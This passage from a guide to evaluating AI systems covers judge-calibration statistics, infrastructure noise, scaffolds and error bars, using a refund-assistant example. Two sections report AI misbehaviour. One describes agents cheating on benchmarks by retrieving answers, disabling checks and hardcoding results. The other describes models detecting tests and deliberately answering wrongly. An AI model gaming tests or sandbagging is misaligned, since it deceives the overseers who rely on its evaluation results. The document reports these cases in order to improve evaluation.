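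Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. In biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 points better, but the raw scores from the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. The judge had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Rogan–Gladen with a shared calibration set put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points behind, so the result was wrong but looked certain. Calibrating the judge separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead.

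Fiedler recommends reporting q1, q0 and J for each system, with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between systems. These checks would have caught the biology failure, but would not clearly have caught a smaller one in mathematics, where the two models were practically tied. The judge's J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, a difference small enough to be chance, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie. A team reusing a calibration set therefore needs some fresh labels for each new system, which reduces the saving.

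A judge's overall error rates can change when the mix of outputs changes, even if it treats each kind of output as before. Suppose the shop's judge catches 80% of bad replies when they are short and 40% when they are long. If three quarters of the bad replies are short, its specificity is 70%. If only a quarter of the new version's bad replies are short, its specificity falls to 50%. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the judge's error rates separately for short and long outputs, correcting each group's score and then combining the corrected scores. This would remove the false improvement if length were its only cause.

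Length is easy to measure, but a team may not know which feature of the writing misleads its judge. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) presents a method that doesn't need a list of biases in advance. It adjusts the judge's verdicts for many overlapping groups of outputs, and it raised accuracy by about 4.6 percentage points on average. The method can correct only errors that follow a pattern in the features it receives, so it might miss errors caused by persuasiveness if no feature captures it.

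### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. Staff label a small random sample of the replies under test, and the shop measures how far the judge's pass rate differs from theirs on that sample. It then adjusts the judge's score on the remaining replies by the same amount:

corrected score = judge's score on unlabelled replies + (staff's score − judge's score on labelled replies)

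Suppose staff pass 167 of 200 replies and the judge passes 160 of the same replies. The judge's score is 3.5 points too low on this sample. If the judge passes 80% of the 1,000 unlabelled replies, adding 3.5 points gives a corrected score of 83.5%. This correction works for any mix of judge mistakes, provided the labelled replies are a random sample. Staff verdicts from settling disputed trials can't be used for it, because the judge probably does worse on disputed replies than on the rest.

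The judge's score can also add more noise than information, so a refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight. If the judge is useless, the best weight is zero, which leaves the staff's own score. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that when the labels are a random sample, even plain PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. With 200 random labels, 1,000 other judged replies and the shop's judge, their formulas give ±8.7 points for Rogan–Gladen, ±5.6 for PPI and ±4.4 for PPI++. The staff's labels alone give ±5.2, so for this judge plain PPI is slightly less precise than the labels alone, and PPI++ is slightly more precise.

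PPI can also correct the average of ratings, such as scores from 1 to 5. Rogan–Gladen can be extended to ratings too, but the team then has to estimate how often the judge gives each possible rating to outputs with each true rating, which takes many labels. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 conference papers and a judge that favoured the middle of a six-point scale. The judge rated 312 papers "weak accept", but the true number was 250. With 200 labelled papers, the correction lowered the estimate to 265.

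### When the data shift

Chen and colleagues favour PPI-type methods because they are more precise, while Lee and colleagues favour Rogan–Gladen because it can remain valid when the data change. Each is right for their own case, because the methods rest on different assumptions. Rogan–Gladen assumes that the judge's error rates on good replies and on bad replies are the same as in the calibration set. PPI assumes that the average gap between the judge's scores and the staff's is the same in the labelled and unlabelled replies. If staff have just labelled a random sample of the replies under test, PPI's assumption holds automatically. If the labels are old, it can fail simply because the product has become better or worse.

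The table shows what happens when the shop keeps using labels collected when the true score was 70% and the judge's score was 72%. It leaves out random variation.

| Change since staff made the labels | True score | Raw score | Rogan–Gladen | PPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 72% | 70% | 70% |
| More replies are bad, but the judge treats each kind as before | 50% | 60% | 50% | 58% |
| Bad replies become more persuasive | 70% | 78% | 80% | 76% |

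In the second row, Rogan–Gladen is exactly right and PPI is eight points too high. In the third, both are wrong, and Rogan–Gladen is further from the true value than the raw score is. New labels from the persuasive version would correct both estimates, so the shop should buy some whenever it changes how the assistant writes. It should then use PPI++, which makes better use of those labels than Rogan–Gladen does. Rogan–Gladen suits runs between label purchases, when the amount of good work may have changed but its style has not.

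However, PPI++ cannot correct for a very poor judge. In Fiedler's biology comparison, it used separate labels for each model and correctly put Gemma ahead, but estimated its lead at 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8. The interval, from 5.9 to 23.7 points, did not contain the true lead. In the mathematics comparison, the interval did contain the true lead.

The judge may also change, for example when its provider updates the model. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a fixed "anchor set" of human-labelled outputs that the current judge rescores at regular intervals. Because the set is fixed, if the judge's scores on it move by more than chance would explain, the judge has changed. In one test, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge. The method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. A common alternative, repeating an ordinary significance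 test after every new observation, raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

Only labels on new replies would reveal the shop's false improvement. An anchor set would not, because the change is in how the new replies are written, and the judge would score the old ones exactly as before.

### Limiting how wrong the judge can be

When labels are scarce, estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be far from the truth, and Rogan–Gladen can give impossible answers. If the shop's judge passed only 25% of replies, the formula would put the share of good replies at −8%.

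Shen and colleagues address this by limiting the judge's sensitivity and specificity to plausible ranges, which they take from the human labels. Within those limits, their method looks for the sensitivity, specificity and true score that together best explain all the labels and verdicts. The ranges narrow as labels accumulate. If the judge has caught seven of ten bad replies, the method allows a specificity from about 51% to 82%. If it has caught 70 of 100, the range is about 64% to 75%.

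On data sets of toxic comments and unsafe model outputs, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++. Sorting outputs by the judge's confidence and setting limits for each group reduced it by up to about 30%, and helped most when there were few labels. The typical error therefore shrank by up to about 5% and 16%, respectively, which is useful but modest.

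If the true error rate lies outside the limits, the estimate is biased, and collecting more judged outputs does not remove the bias. When failures are rare, the estimate is especially sensitive to how often the judge wrongly fails good outputs, because most outputs are good. A team with 50 labels may reasonably accept a small bias for a steadier estimate. A team with thousands of labels gains little from the limits and should probably drop them.

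### How many labels a judge can save

In PPI++, how much a judge improves the precision of an estimate depends on the correlation ρ between its verdicts and the human ones. With unlimited judged outputs, m human labels give as precise an estimate as m / (1 − ρ²) labels would without a judge. For the shop, ρ² is about 0.31, so 200 labels could match the precision of at most about 290 labels without a judge. With 1,000 judged replies, they match about 270.

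Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method that gives unbiased estimates can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many outputs the judge scores. In their experiments on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the savings were usually smaller. They exceeded half only when a leading model judged a much weaker one.

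This matters most for evaluations of the newest models, since the best available judge may be no better than the model under test. The limit does not apply when the judge is more accurate than the model, which can happen if the judge has an answer key or other information that the model lacked. The shop's judge reads the order record and the final refund record, so it may find mistakes that the assistant could not avoid. The limit also does not apply to the method from Shen and colleagues, which accepts some bias, but its reported gains are too small to change the conclusion. A shop that needs 400 labels for a precise enough score can expect to need at least 200 even with a judge about as good as its assistant.

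### When the human labels are wrong

Rogan–Gladen and PPI both treat the human labels as the truth. They correct for the difference between the judge and the staff, so the corrected score estimates how many replies the staff would pass. If the staff misunderstand the refund policy, the corrected score will reflect their misunderstanding.

Human labeling mistakes also distort the judge's measured error rates. Suppose 800 of 1,000 replies are good and 200 are bad, and staff mislabel 5% of each group at random. They then label 230 replies as bad, including 40 that are actually good. A judge with the usual 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity rates 137 of those 230 as bad, so its specificity appears to be only 60%. Because good replies far outnumber bad ones, a 5% labeling error rate makes about 17% of the "bad" labels wrong.

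Mistakes that the judge and the staff share have the opposite effect. If the judge catches 70 of 100 bad replies, and staff catch the same 70 but only 10 of the other 30, staff label 80 replies as bad. The judge's specificity then appears to be 70 out of 80, or 88%, when it is really 70%. Collecting more labels from the same staff would not correct this error.

If another model produces the labels, that model also has to be checked against people. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that human experts scored 15 of its 54 code-quality cases, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. The reported agreement is therefore mostly agreement with a model. Having people label everything would avoid this, but as Shankar and colleagues point out, it would defeat the purpose of having a judge.

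One response is to resolve disagreements between people before calculating anything. Lee and colleagues assume that a team has a fixed procedure for this, like the shop's for disputed trials. Every reply then has a single label, but that label may still be wrong. The team may have deferred to its most senior member, and a mistake that everyone makes never comes up for discussion.

Discussion between AI judges does not replace checking them against people. Feng and colleagues tested a system in which several copies of a model debate before giving a verdict. In three of four comparisons, its verdicts were less consistent than a single judge's.

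A team can also model the disagreement between reviewers instead of resolving it. If three of five qualified reviewers find a reply clear, its label can be 0.6 instead of "pass", and the final score then estimates how often a reviewer would approve. Lee and colleagues mention this kind of target as a possible extension of their method. It suits clarity and tone, but it makes little sense for facts, such as whether a customer is owed $40, because they don't depend on how many reviewers agree.

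For factual labels, a statistical model can estimate the reviewers' own error rates from how often they agree. Suppose two reviewers are equally accurate, make mistakes independently and agree on 82% of replies. Each could be right 90% of the time, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, but they would agree equally often if each were right only 10% of the time. The team therefore has to assume that its reviewers are usually right, and that their mistakes are independent. If both learned the policy from the same outdated handbook, they could agree on nearly everything and still be wrong about many of the same replies.

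The third approach tests the judge's consistency and needs no labels. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, at least one of those verdicts must be wrong, regardless of which answer is best. Feng and colleagues count the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for a judge's preferences to form a consistent ranking, which gives a minimum for its number of errors. Across 13 models, this count closely tracked the error rates measured against human labels (a rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 would mean an identical order). A full test of about 19,500 judgements costs less than $7, and they estimate that people would need about 100 days and $82,000 for the same work.

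Checking whether a judge contradicts itself is an easy way to reject bad judges, but it cannot show that a judge is good, since one that always prefers the longer reply would also pass. The evidence that consistency is associated with accuracy also relies on human labels, so the original problem remains.

Feng and colleagues found that human judgments were inconsistent on about a third of the harder pairs and 14.5% of the easier ones, which they take as a sign that human labels are an unreliable standard. But they gave the two orders of each pair to different people, so these figures include ordinary differences of opinion. A model's figures don't, because the same model judges both orders. The comparison may therefore make individual people look less consistent than they are.

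For factual criteria, the shop can avoid part of the problem by planting errors, as one test of an AI reviewer did. It can take 50 replies that match the order record, change the refund amount or delivery date in each, and mix them with the unaltered ones. The share of altered replies that the judge fails is its specificity for that kind of mistake, and measuring it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The shop can also give the same replies to its staff to measure how often they miss such errors. However, the result applies only to the kinds of mistakes that were planted, and the assistant's own mistakes may be harder to spot than a changed date.

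## Running the test so that the score reflects the system

Graders score whatever a trial produces, including accidental faults. If the company hosting the refund shop's model cuts off a reply halfway through, the graders will rightly fail that reply, even if the assistant had made the right decision. The prompt, the sampling settings, the scaffold and its tools, the model's provider, the computer and the spending limit can all change the result before a grader sees it.

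### Prompts and settings

Even a very simple benchmark can be run in different ways. To run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, the evaluator sends the model each question with four options and reads off a letter. Epoch AI compared four popular implementations and found that each did this differently. One prompts the model to think step by step, while another prompts it only for the letter. The default temperature is 0 in one, 0.5 in two and 1 in the fourth.

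Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, and the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Repeated runs of a single implementation varied about as much, so the differences could be due to chance. On simple benchmarks, the exact wording of the prompt probably matters little for modern reasoning models, although it mattered more for older ones. It can still matter a lot for agents.

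### Choosing a scaffold

Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold moved SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. The scaffold has this much influence because it supplies the model's tools as well as its instructions. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) cites evidence that adding a missing tool often improves performance by more than 10%.

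To compare models, evaluators usually run them all in one standard scaffold, such as mini-SWE-agent. If they adapted the scaffold to each model, the scores would partly reflect how much work they had put into each. But a standard scaffold can suit some models better than others. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks. On one set of web-browsing tasks, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold, and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. It is worth checking whether the models rank in the same order in a second scaffold.

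To find out what a model can do, evaluators need the best scaffold available, which for coding may be a commercial product such as Claude Code. Kapoor and colleagues found that scaffolds built for a particular benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 20 of 24 comparisons. A safety tester who used only a basic scaffold might conclude that a model cannot do something dangerous when it could with a better one. But commercial products keep changing, so others may be unable to repeat the test.

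To predict how a product will perform, a team should test the product's own scaffold. The shop can't use the live payment tool in a test, so it needs a substitute that takes as long to respond and fails in the same ways.

### The model's provider

The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that define it, and many companies then rent out copies. When Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, each model's score varied by provider, even though copies of the same model should perform alike.

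Some providers rejected requests when too many arrived at once. Others returned empty or truncated replies, or allowed shorter replies than they advertised. When Epoch AI used Amazon's service through an intermediary called OpenRouter, gpt-oss's reasoning effort setting did not arrive correctly, so all three levels performed the same. Providers also handled GLM-4.6, then a new model, noticeably worse than established models, which is a problem because people most want to test new models.

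The programming interface can also affect the score. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench between its own interface and the common one that most providers support. Before an expensive run, a team can test its chosen provider on a benchmark with a known score and check whether the result is roughly the same.

The team also has to decide how to count provider errors. Suppose 12 of the shop's 200 trials end in one, and 172 of the other 188 pass. The score is 86% if the errors count as failures and 91% if the shop leaves them out. To compare models, the shop should rerun those 12 trials, because the errors reveal little about the model. To predict what customers will experience, it should count them as failures, since customers will get these errors too. Either way, it should report the number of errors.

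### Memory and processor limits

The memory and processing power available to a coding agent affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a 2026 experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose creators recommend an amount of each for every task. Anthropic ran the same Claude model on the same tasks under six resource settings, from exactly the recommended amounts to no limit.

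At the strictest setting, the system shut down any trial that exceeded its limit, even briefly, and infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of trials. With no limit, they ended 0.5%, and the model scored six points higher.

The errors explain only part of that gain. Tripling the allowance cut the error rate to 2.1%, but the score changed by no more than chance would explain, because most of the trials that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit cut errors by only another 1.6 points, yet the score rose by almost four points because the agent was now succeeding with methods that tighter limits had ruled out. In one task that involves fitting a statistical model, some models begin by installing a large collection of data-science software. Under a tight limit, they run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch, which needs much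 less memory.

Extra resources made the test more stable up to about three times the recommended amount, but beyond that they changed what it measured. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leaderboard gaps of less than three points unless the set-ups are known to match.

The Terminal-Bench team used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0, and gave every task eight hours, which leading models rarely exceed. It now treats any change to the agent's environment as a reason to rerun every model. Buchanan, Linderman and Re point out in *Benchmarks as Software* that environments can also change unintentionally as the outside software they depend on changes, so a team should fix the version of everything it installs.

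### The spending limit

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) an agent may use. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising this limit from one million to ten million tokens improved results on software engineering tasks by about 25%. In the institute's own set of hacking exercises, about 8% of the tasks were solved only when the limit was ten million tokens or more.

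The extra tokens did not help on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, where every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks larger budgets help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written. Raising a model's reasoning setting does not always improve accuracy either. In 21 of 36 comparisons by Kapoor and colleagues, the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy, although the models tested were from 2025 or earlier.

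A low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, because agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a person longer. AISI reports results as a time horizon, meaning the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. On AISI's hacking exercises, the best current models had a horizon of about two hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. Newer models also gained more from the higher limit than older ones did, so the low limit made progress look slower than it was.

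If a score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. AISI therefore recommends reporting a curve of scores at different budgets. The shop only needs to know how its assistant will perform in live use, so it can test with the limit that the live version will have. It should still count the trials that reach the limit. If 20 of the 28 failures reached it, raising the limit might be cheaper than switching to a better model.

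### A clean start for each trial

Suppose the shop runs the kettle task five times without restoring the order database between trials. In the first trial, the assistant refunds the $40. In the second, the order already shows a refund, so the assistant correctly declines to issue another. The code grader checks for exactly one $40 refund and finds the one from the first trial, so it passes the second trial, as it would have even if the assistant had crashed.

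Work left over from earlier trials can also give away answers. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the record of code changes from previous trials.

Trials that share a computer may also fail together. If the shop runs all 200 trials at once and overloads its test database, 30 might fail for that one reason, which is unrelated to refunds.

Each trial therefore needs a fresh copy of the database and files, and any memory the assistant keeps about customers must start empty. To check that the reset works, the shop can run the suite normally and then run it again with an assistant that does nothing. If the code grader passes the idle assistant on any task that calls for a refund, something has been left over from the first run.

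### Passing without doing the task

Even from a clean start, an agent may pass a task in a way its designers didn't intend. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman call this cheating when it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators built it. An agent can cheat in this sense without intending to deceive. They searched old transcripts at CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, and found that some agents had looked up the answers online and others had got past the grader, for example by disabling checks in the code. Their figures, which are lower bounds, put successful cheating at 0.1% to 0.3% of transcripts for each type they counted in two public benchmarks, and at 4.8% in an internal one.

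More recent results are much worse. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how the coding company Cursor audited 731 SWE-Bench Pro attempts by Claude Opus 4.8. An AI auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. It had usually found the fix on the public web, and sometimes in the project's history.

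Cursor then removed the history, blocked most internet access and ran the test again. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. Cursor has an interest in these results because it promotes its own private benchmark, but it also published the large drop for its own model. The results fit OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark, which implies that correct work can reliably pass only about 75% of the tasks. Opus 4.8 scored well above that level before the restrictions and slightly below it after them.

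The drop of 14 points is much smaller than the share of retrieved answers, so the model could apparently have solved many of those tasks without looking up the answer. Looking up a known fix is sensible in real work, but most new bugs have no published fix, and the lower score is the better guide for those.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked for cheating tried to cheat in some of the institute's hacking tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates including 9.1% of runs for Claude Opus 4.7 and 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These rates count attempts, many of which may have failed, so they are not comparable with CAISI's figures. AISI saw no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more, and thinks how developers train a model also matters.

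Cheating can make a result almost meaningless. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, here meaning the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. The result was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting the attempts as failures may be too harsh, because the model might have been able to do the tasks honestly, while discarding them removed several of the long tasks that METR most needed.

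It is better to close the loophole and run the task again. The shop should keep answer keys and grading code where the assistant cannot reach them, and remove extra fields such as "expected decision" from its test records. The instructions should state what the assistant may not do, because an unwritten rule is hard to enforce fairly. Asking the model afterwards is not enough, because in AISI's tests, models described their attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time and often did not mention it in their written reasoning.

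Weak isolation can also endanger people outside the test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes changes the institute made after agents in a hacking test took action against real people. The institute tightened internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they run, and reconsidered how it designs them.

### When a model suspects a test

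A model may also behave differently because it has worked out that it is being tested. Current models often suspect this. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI testing in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer models can also often tell when they are being tested.

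Models have sometimes behaved differently when they suspected they were being tested. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should deliberately answer some incorrectly. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities may therefore understate what a model can do. On a test of good behaviour, the score would probably be too high, because the model would act more carefully than it does with real users. Running more trials would not correct either error, because each trial would have the same flaw.

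Small details can reveal to a model that it is being tested. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a safety benchmark whose error messages showed a folder named "benchmark". AIAIAI.FYI advises developers to use realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can also reveal a test.

Most of this evidence comes from safety tests and coding benchmarks, and it is unclear how much the problem affects a test of refund decisions. The shop can get some idea by running the same 50 requests twice, once with customers called "Test User 1" and orders numbered 0001 to 0050, and once with realistic names and numbers. A clear difference would be a warning. No difference would be weaker reassurance, because the model might recognise both versions as tests. The shop can only find out whether the assistant behaves the same way with customers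 by checking a sample of its real decisions.

### Reading the transcripts

Most of these faults leave the score looking normal, so the way to find them is to read the transcripts. Kapoor and colleagues searched 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks with Docent, a tool that uses language models to look for particular behaviour, and checked a sample of its findings by hand.

In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent met at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Some agents succeeded by taking shortcuts. In eight cases, they found the benchmark's answers online, and other agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, agents were supposed to return a blank answer if they could not find the information, but the scaffold's instructions gave a different way to record this.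 Some models therefore submitted an explanation of why they had no answer, and the grader treated it as an answer.

The search also revealed a serious fault in a tau-bench scaffold, which gave the agent worked examples from the benchmark itself. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this after paying for the runs and had to discard the results. They could probably have found the fault for less money by reading a few transcripts from a small trial run.

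Dubois and colleagues describe a procedure for this kind of review that the shop could adapt. It begins with a question, such as whether anything other than the assistant's ability affected the scores. The shop then collects complete records, including the instructions, tool responses, errors, grades and graders' reasons. Readers need the instructions to tell whether an agent broke them.

Next, somebody reads a sample. It should include passes and failures, and some transcripts that look odd:

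- trials that hit a limit or ended in an error
- passes that took suspiciously few steps
- tasks that the assistant sometimes passes and sometimes fails
- failures on easy tasks by an assistant that passes harder ones

For 200 trials, the shop might read ten ordinary passes and ten ordinary failures in full, plus everything on this list. Whoever reads them should note each problem and where it occurred.

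Once evaluators know what to look for, they can automate the search. A keyword search is enough for standard error messages but misses behaviour that models express in many ways. When Dubois and colleagues investigated unexpectedly low scores on a set of hacking tasks, they found agents refusing to continue. Searching for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" caught only some of the refusals, so they had a language model sort whole transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. They recommend having the model explain its reasoning before it gives a verdict and cite the relevant lines, because models sometimes report things that are not in the transcript.

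The AI reviewer is another AI judge and needs the same checks against people's labels, including on transcripts it did not flag.

The shop should then compare how often each problem occurs in passes and in failures. If the order tool times out in 40% of both, the timeouts may not be causing the failures. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed when they verified their work, but that does not prove that verification helped, because agents may find it easier to check their work on easy tasks. To find out whether the timeouts matter, the shop can fix the tool and run the test again.

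Transcripts can also reveal weaknesses that matter more in use than in the test. Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 airline tasks from tau-bench in which a simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored similarly on the benchmark, but the simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the policy about four times as often. An assistant with that weakness could cost the shop money once real customers learned that arguing works.

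After any repair, the shop should rerun the whole suite for every version it is comparing. If it reran only the 28 failures and half passed by luck, the score would rise from 86% to 93% even if the repair had done nothing.

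## Telling a real difference from chance

Suppose the shop has fixed every fault in its set-up, and its assistant passes 160 of the 200 tasks, or 80%. If the shop ran the same suite again, the assistant might pass 157 or 164. It might also have scored differently if staff had chosen 200 other refund requests. The score therefore has a margin of error even if the graders are perfect. If an AI judge does some of the grading, its mistakes widen the margin.

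### Two sources of chance

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a suite as a random sample from a much larger set that the team could have used. Chance then affects the score in two ways. The sample may contain unusually many hard tasks, and on any one task the system may be lucky or unlucky. If a team runs n tasks K times each, the variance of the score is

variance = (variance between tasks + variance within tasks / K) / n

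The variance between tasks measures how much the system's chance of success differs across tasks. The variance within tasks measures how much its results vary across repeats of the same task. Repeating each task reduces only the effect of the variance within tasks, while adding tasks reduces the effect of both.

The standard error is the square root of the variance, and the usual 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. Suppose the assistant's chance of success varies evenly across the 200 tasks, from 0% on the hardest to 100% on the easiest. With one trial per task, the margin is ±6.9 points. Four trials per task reduce it to ±4.9, but adding more trials can't bring it below ±4.0.

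If a model gets one pass-or-fail trial on each of n tasks and its pass rate is p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so a score of 77% has a standard error of √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or 3.0 points, and a margin of about ±6 points. The model's true pass rate on questions of this kind could reasonably be anywhere from 71% to 83%.

A team that runs 200 tasks five times each should average the five results for each task and calculate the standard error from the 200 averages. Entering n = 1,000 in the formula would give a margin of ±2.5 points for a score of 80%. But if the assistant always passes or always fails each task, the four extra trials add no information, and the correct margin is still ±5.5 points.

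### How much agents vary between runs

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much coding agents' scores vary between runs on SWE-bench Verified. They tested three open models, each with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran every combination ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 trials. Depending on the combination, the best of the ten runs scored 2.2 to 6.0 points higher than the worst.

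Small differences early in a trial can decide how it ends. In one example, two runs of the same model were identical for the first 93 tokens. In one run, the model then wrote a plan to search for a particular piece of code, searched a single file, and eventually put its fix in the wrong place. In the other, it wrote a plan to check the project's source code, searched a whole folder, and solved the task.

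Both of those runs were at temperature zero, which did not make the scores steadier and lowered one model's average from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce variation, because it can turn variation within tasks into variation between tasks. For example, suppose a model answers one true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. At temperature zero, it may always get the first right and the second wrong. The results no longer change from run to run, but the score now depends more on which questions the team chose, and repeated trials can no longer make it more precise.

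Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a true two-point improvement on this benchmark takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. They assume typical variation between runs, a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The models they tested are far behind today's best, so the numbers may not apply to other agents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends measuring the variation in one's own system before treating a change of a few points as an improvement.

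Those run counts also account only for chance variation between trials. They can show that one agent is better at these 500 tasks, but not that it would be better at another 500. NIST's guidance *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the questions that could have been in the set. The usual formula for the margin of error suits generalized accuracy but gives too wide a margin for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark without there being enough evidence that they differ on similar questions. The shop needs to know generalized accuracy because it will get new requests from new customers.

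Keller and colleagues also recommend generalized linear mixed models, an established statistical method that few AI evaluators use. Here, it uses all the results to estimate each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability together. They tried it on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks, and it often gave narrower margins of error than simple averages. But it depends on more assumptions about the data, which the evaluator has to check.

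The method can also show whether a team needs more questions or more trials. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guidance, compares two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. One set is about small tables of data, and the other is about whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more consistent across repeated trials of the same table question, but their success varied more between table questions. Extra trials would therefore be more useful for the logic set, and extra questions for the table set.

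### Comparing two versions on the same tasks

Suppose a new version of the refund assistant passes 168 of the 200 tasks, while the old version passed 160. If the shop treats the two results as independent, it adds the two variances:

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 200 + 0.84 × 0.16 / 200) = 3.8 points

The improvement is then 4 ± 7.5 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

But both versions attempted the same tasks, and the shop can compare them task by task. Both pass 154 tasks and both fail 26. The new version alone passes 14, and the old version alone passes six. Only those 20 tasks distinguish the versions. The standard error of the difference is

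√((share of tasks with different results − difference²) / n) = √((0.10 − 0.04²) / 200) = 2.2 points

The improvement is now 4 ± 4.3 points. The margin is much smaller because a hard task tends to lower both scores, so its difficulty mostly cancels out when the shop subtracts one score from the other.

The range still includes zero, but only just. Counting the tasks that favoured each version leads to a similar conclusion. If the versions were equally good, each of the 20 tasks would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to six would happen about 12% of the time. These results do not prove that the versions are equally good, because the data are also compatible with an improvement of eight points.

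With four times as many tasks and the same proportions, the result would be 4 ± 2.2 points, which is clear evidence of an improvement. The shop can estimate in advance how many tasks it needs. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d, Miller's formula becomes

number of tasks = 7.85 × (variance of the task-by-task differences) / d²

The variance here is 0.10 − 0.04², or 0.098, so detecting a four-point improvement takes about 480 tasks. With its 200 tasks, the shop can reliably detect only differences of about six points or more.

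Repeated trials help more when evaluators compare models than when they score a single one. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, analysed more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that when evaluators pair the results, comparing them task by task, random variation between trials usually contributes more to the remaining uncertainty than the choice of tasks does. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half the problems have to differ by about 11 points to be told apart from chance if evaluators treat their scores as independent. Either pairing the results or averaging over many trials lowers this to about eight points. Doing both lowers it to between two and four, because pairing removes most of the effect of task difficulty and averaging removes the variation between trials.

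Miller gives a similar example with 198 questions, in which running ten trials per question instead of one reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Both figures are slightly too high because of an arithmetic slip, and Miller's stated assumptions give 12.9 and 6.8, but the conclusion is the same.

If half the variance in the shop's comparison comes from random variation between trials, running each version four times would reduce the margin of error from ±4.3 points to ±3.4. More trials cost more, and Wang's evidence comes only from tests with right and wrong answers, so the shop should first run a few repeats to see how often its own results change.

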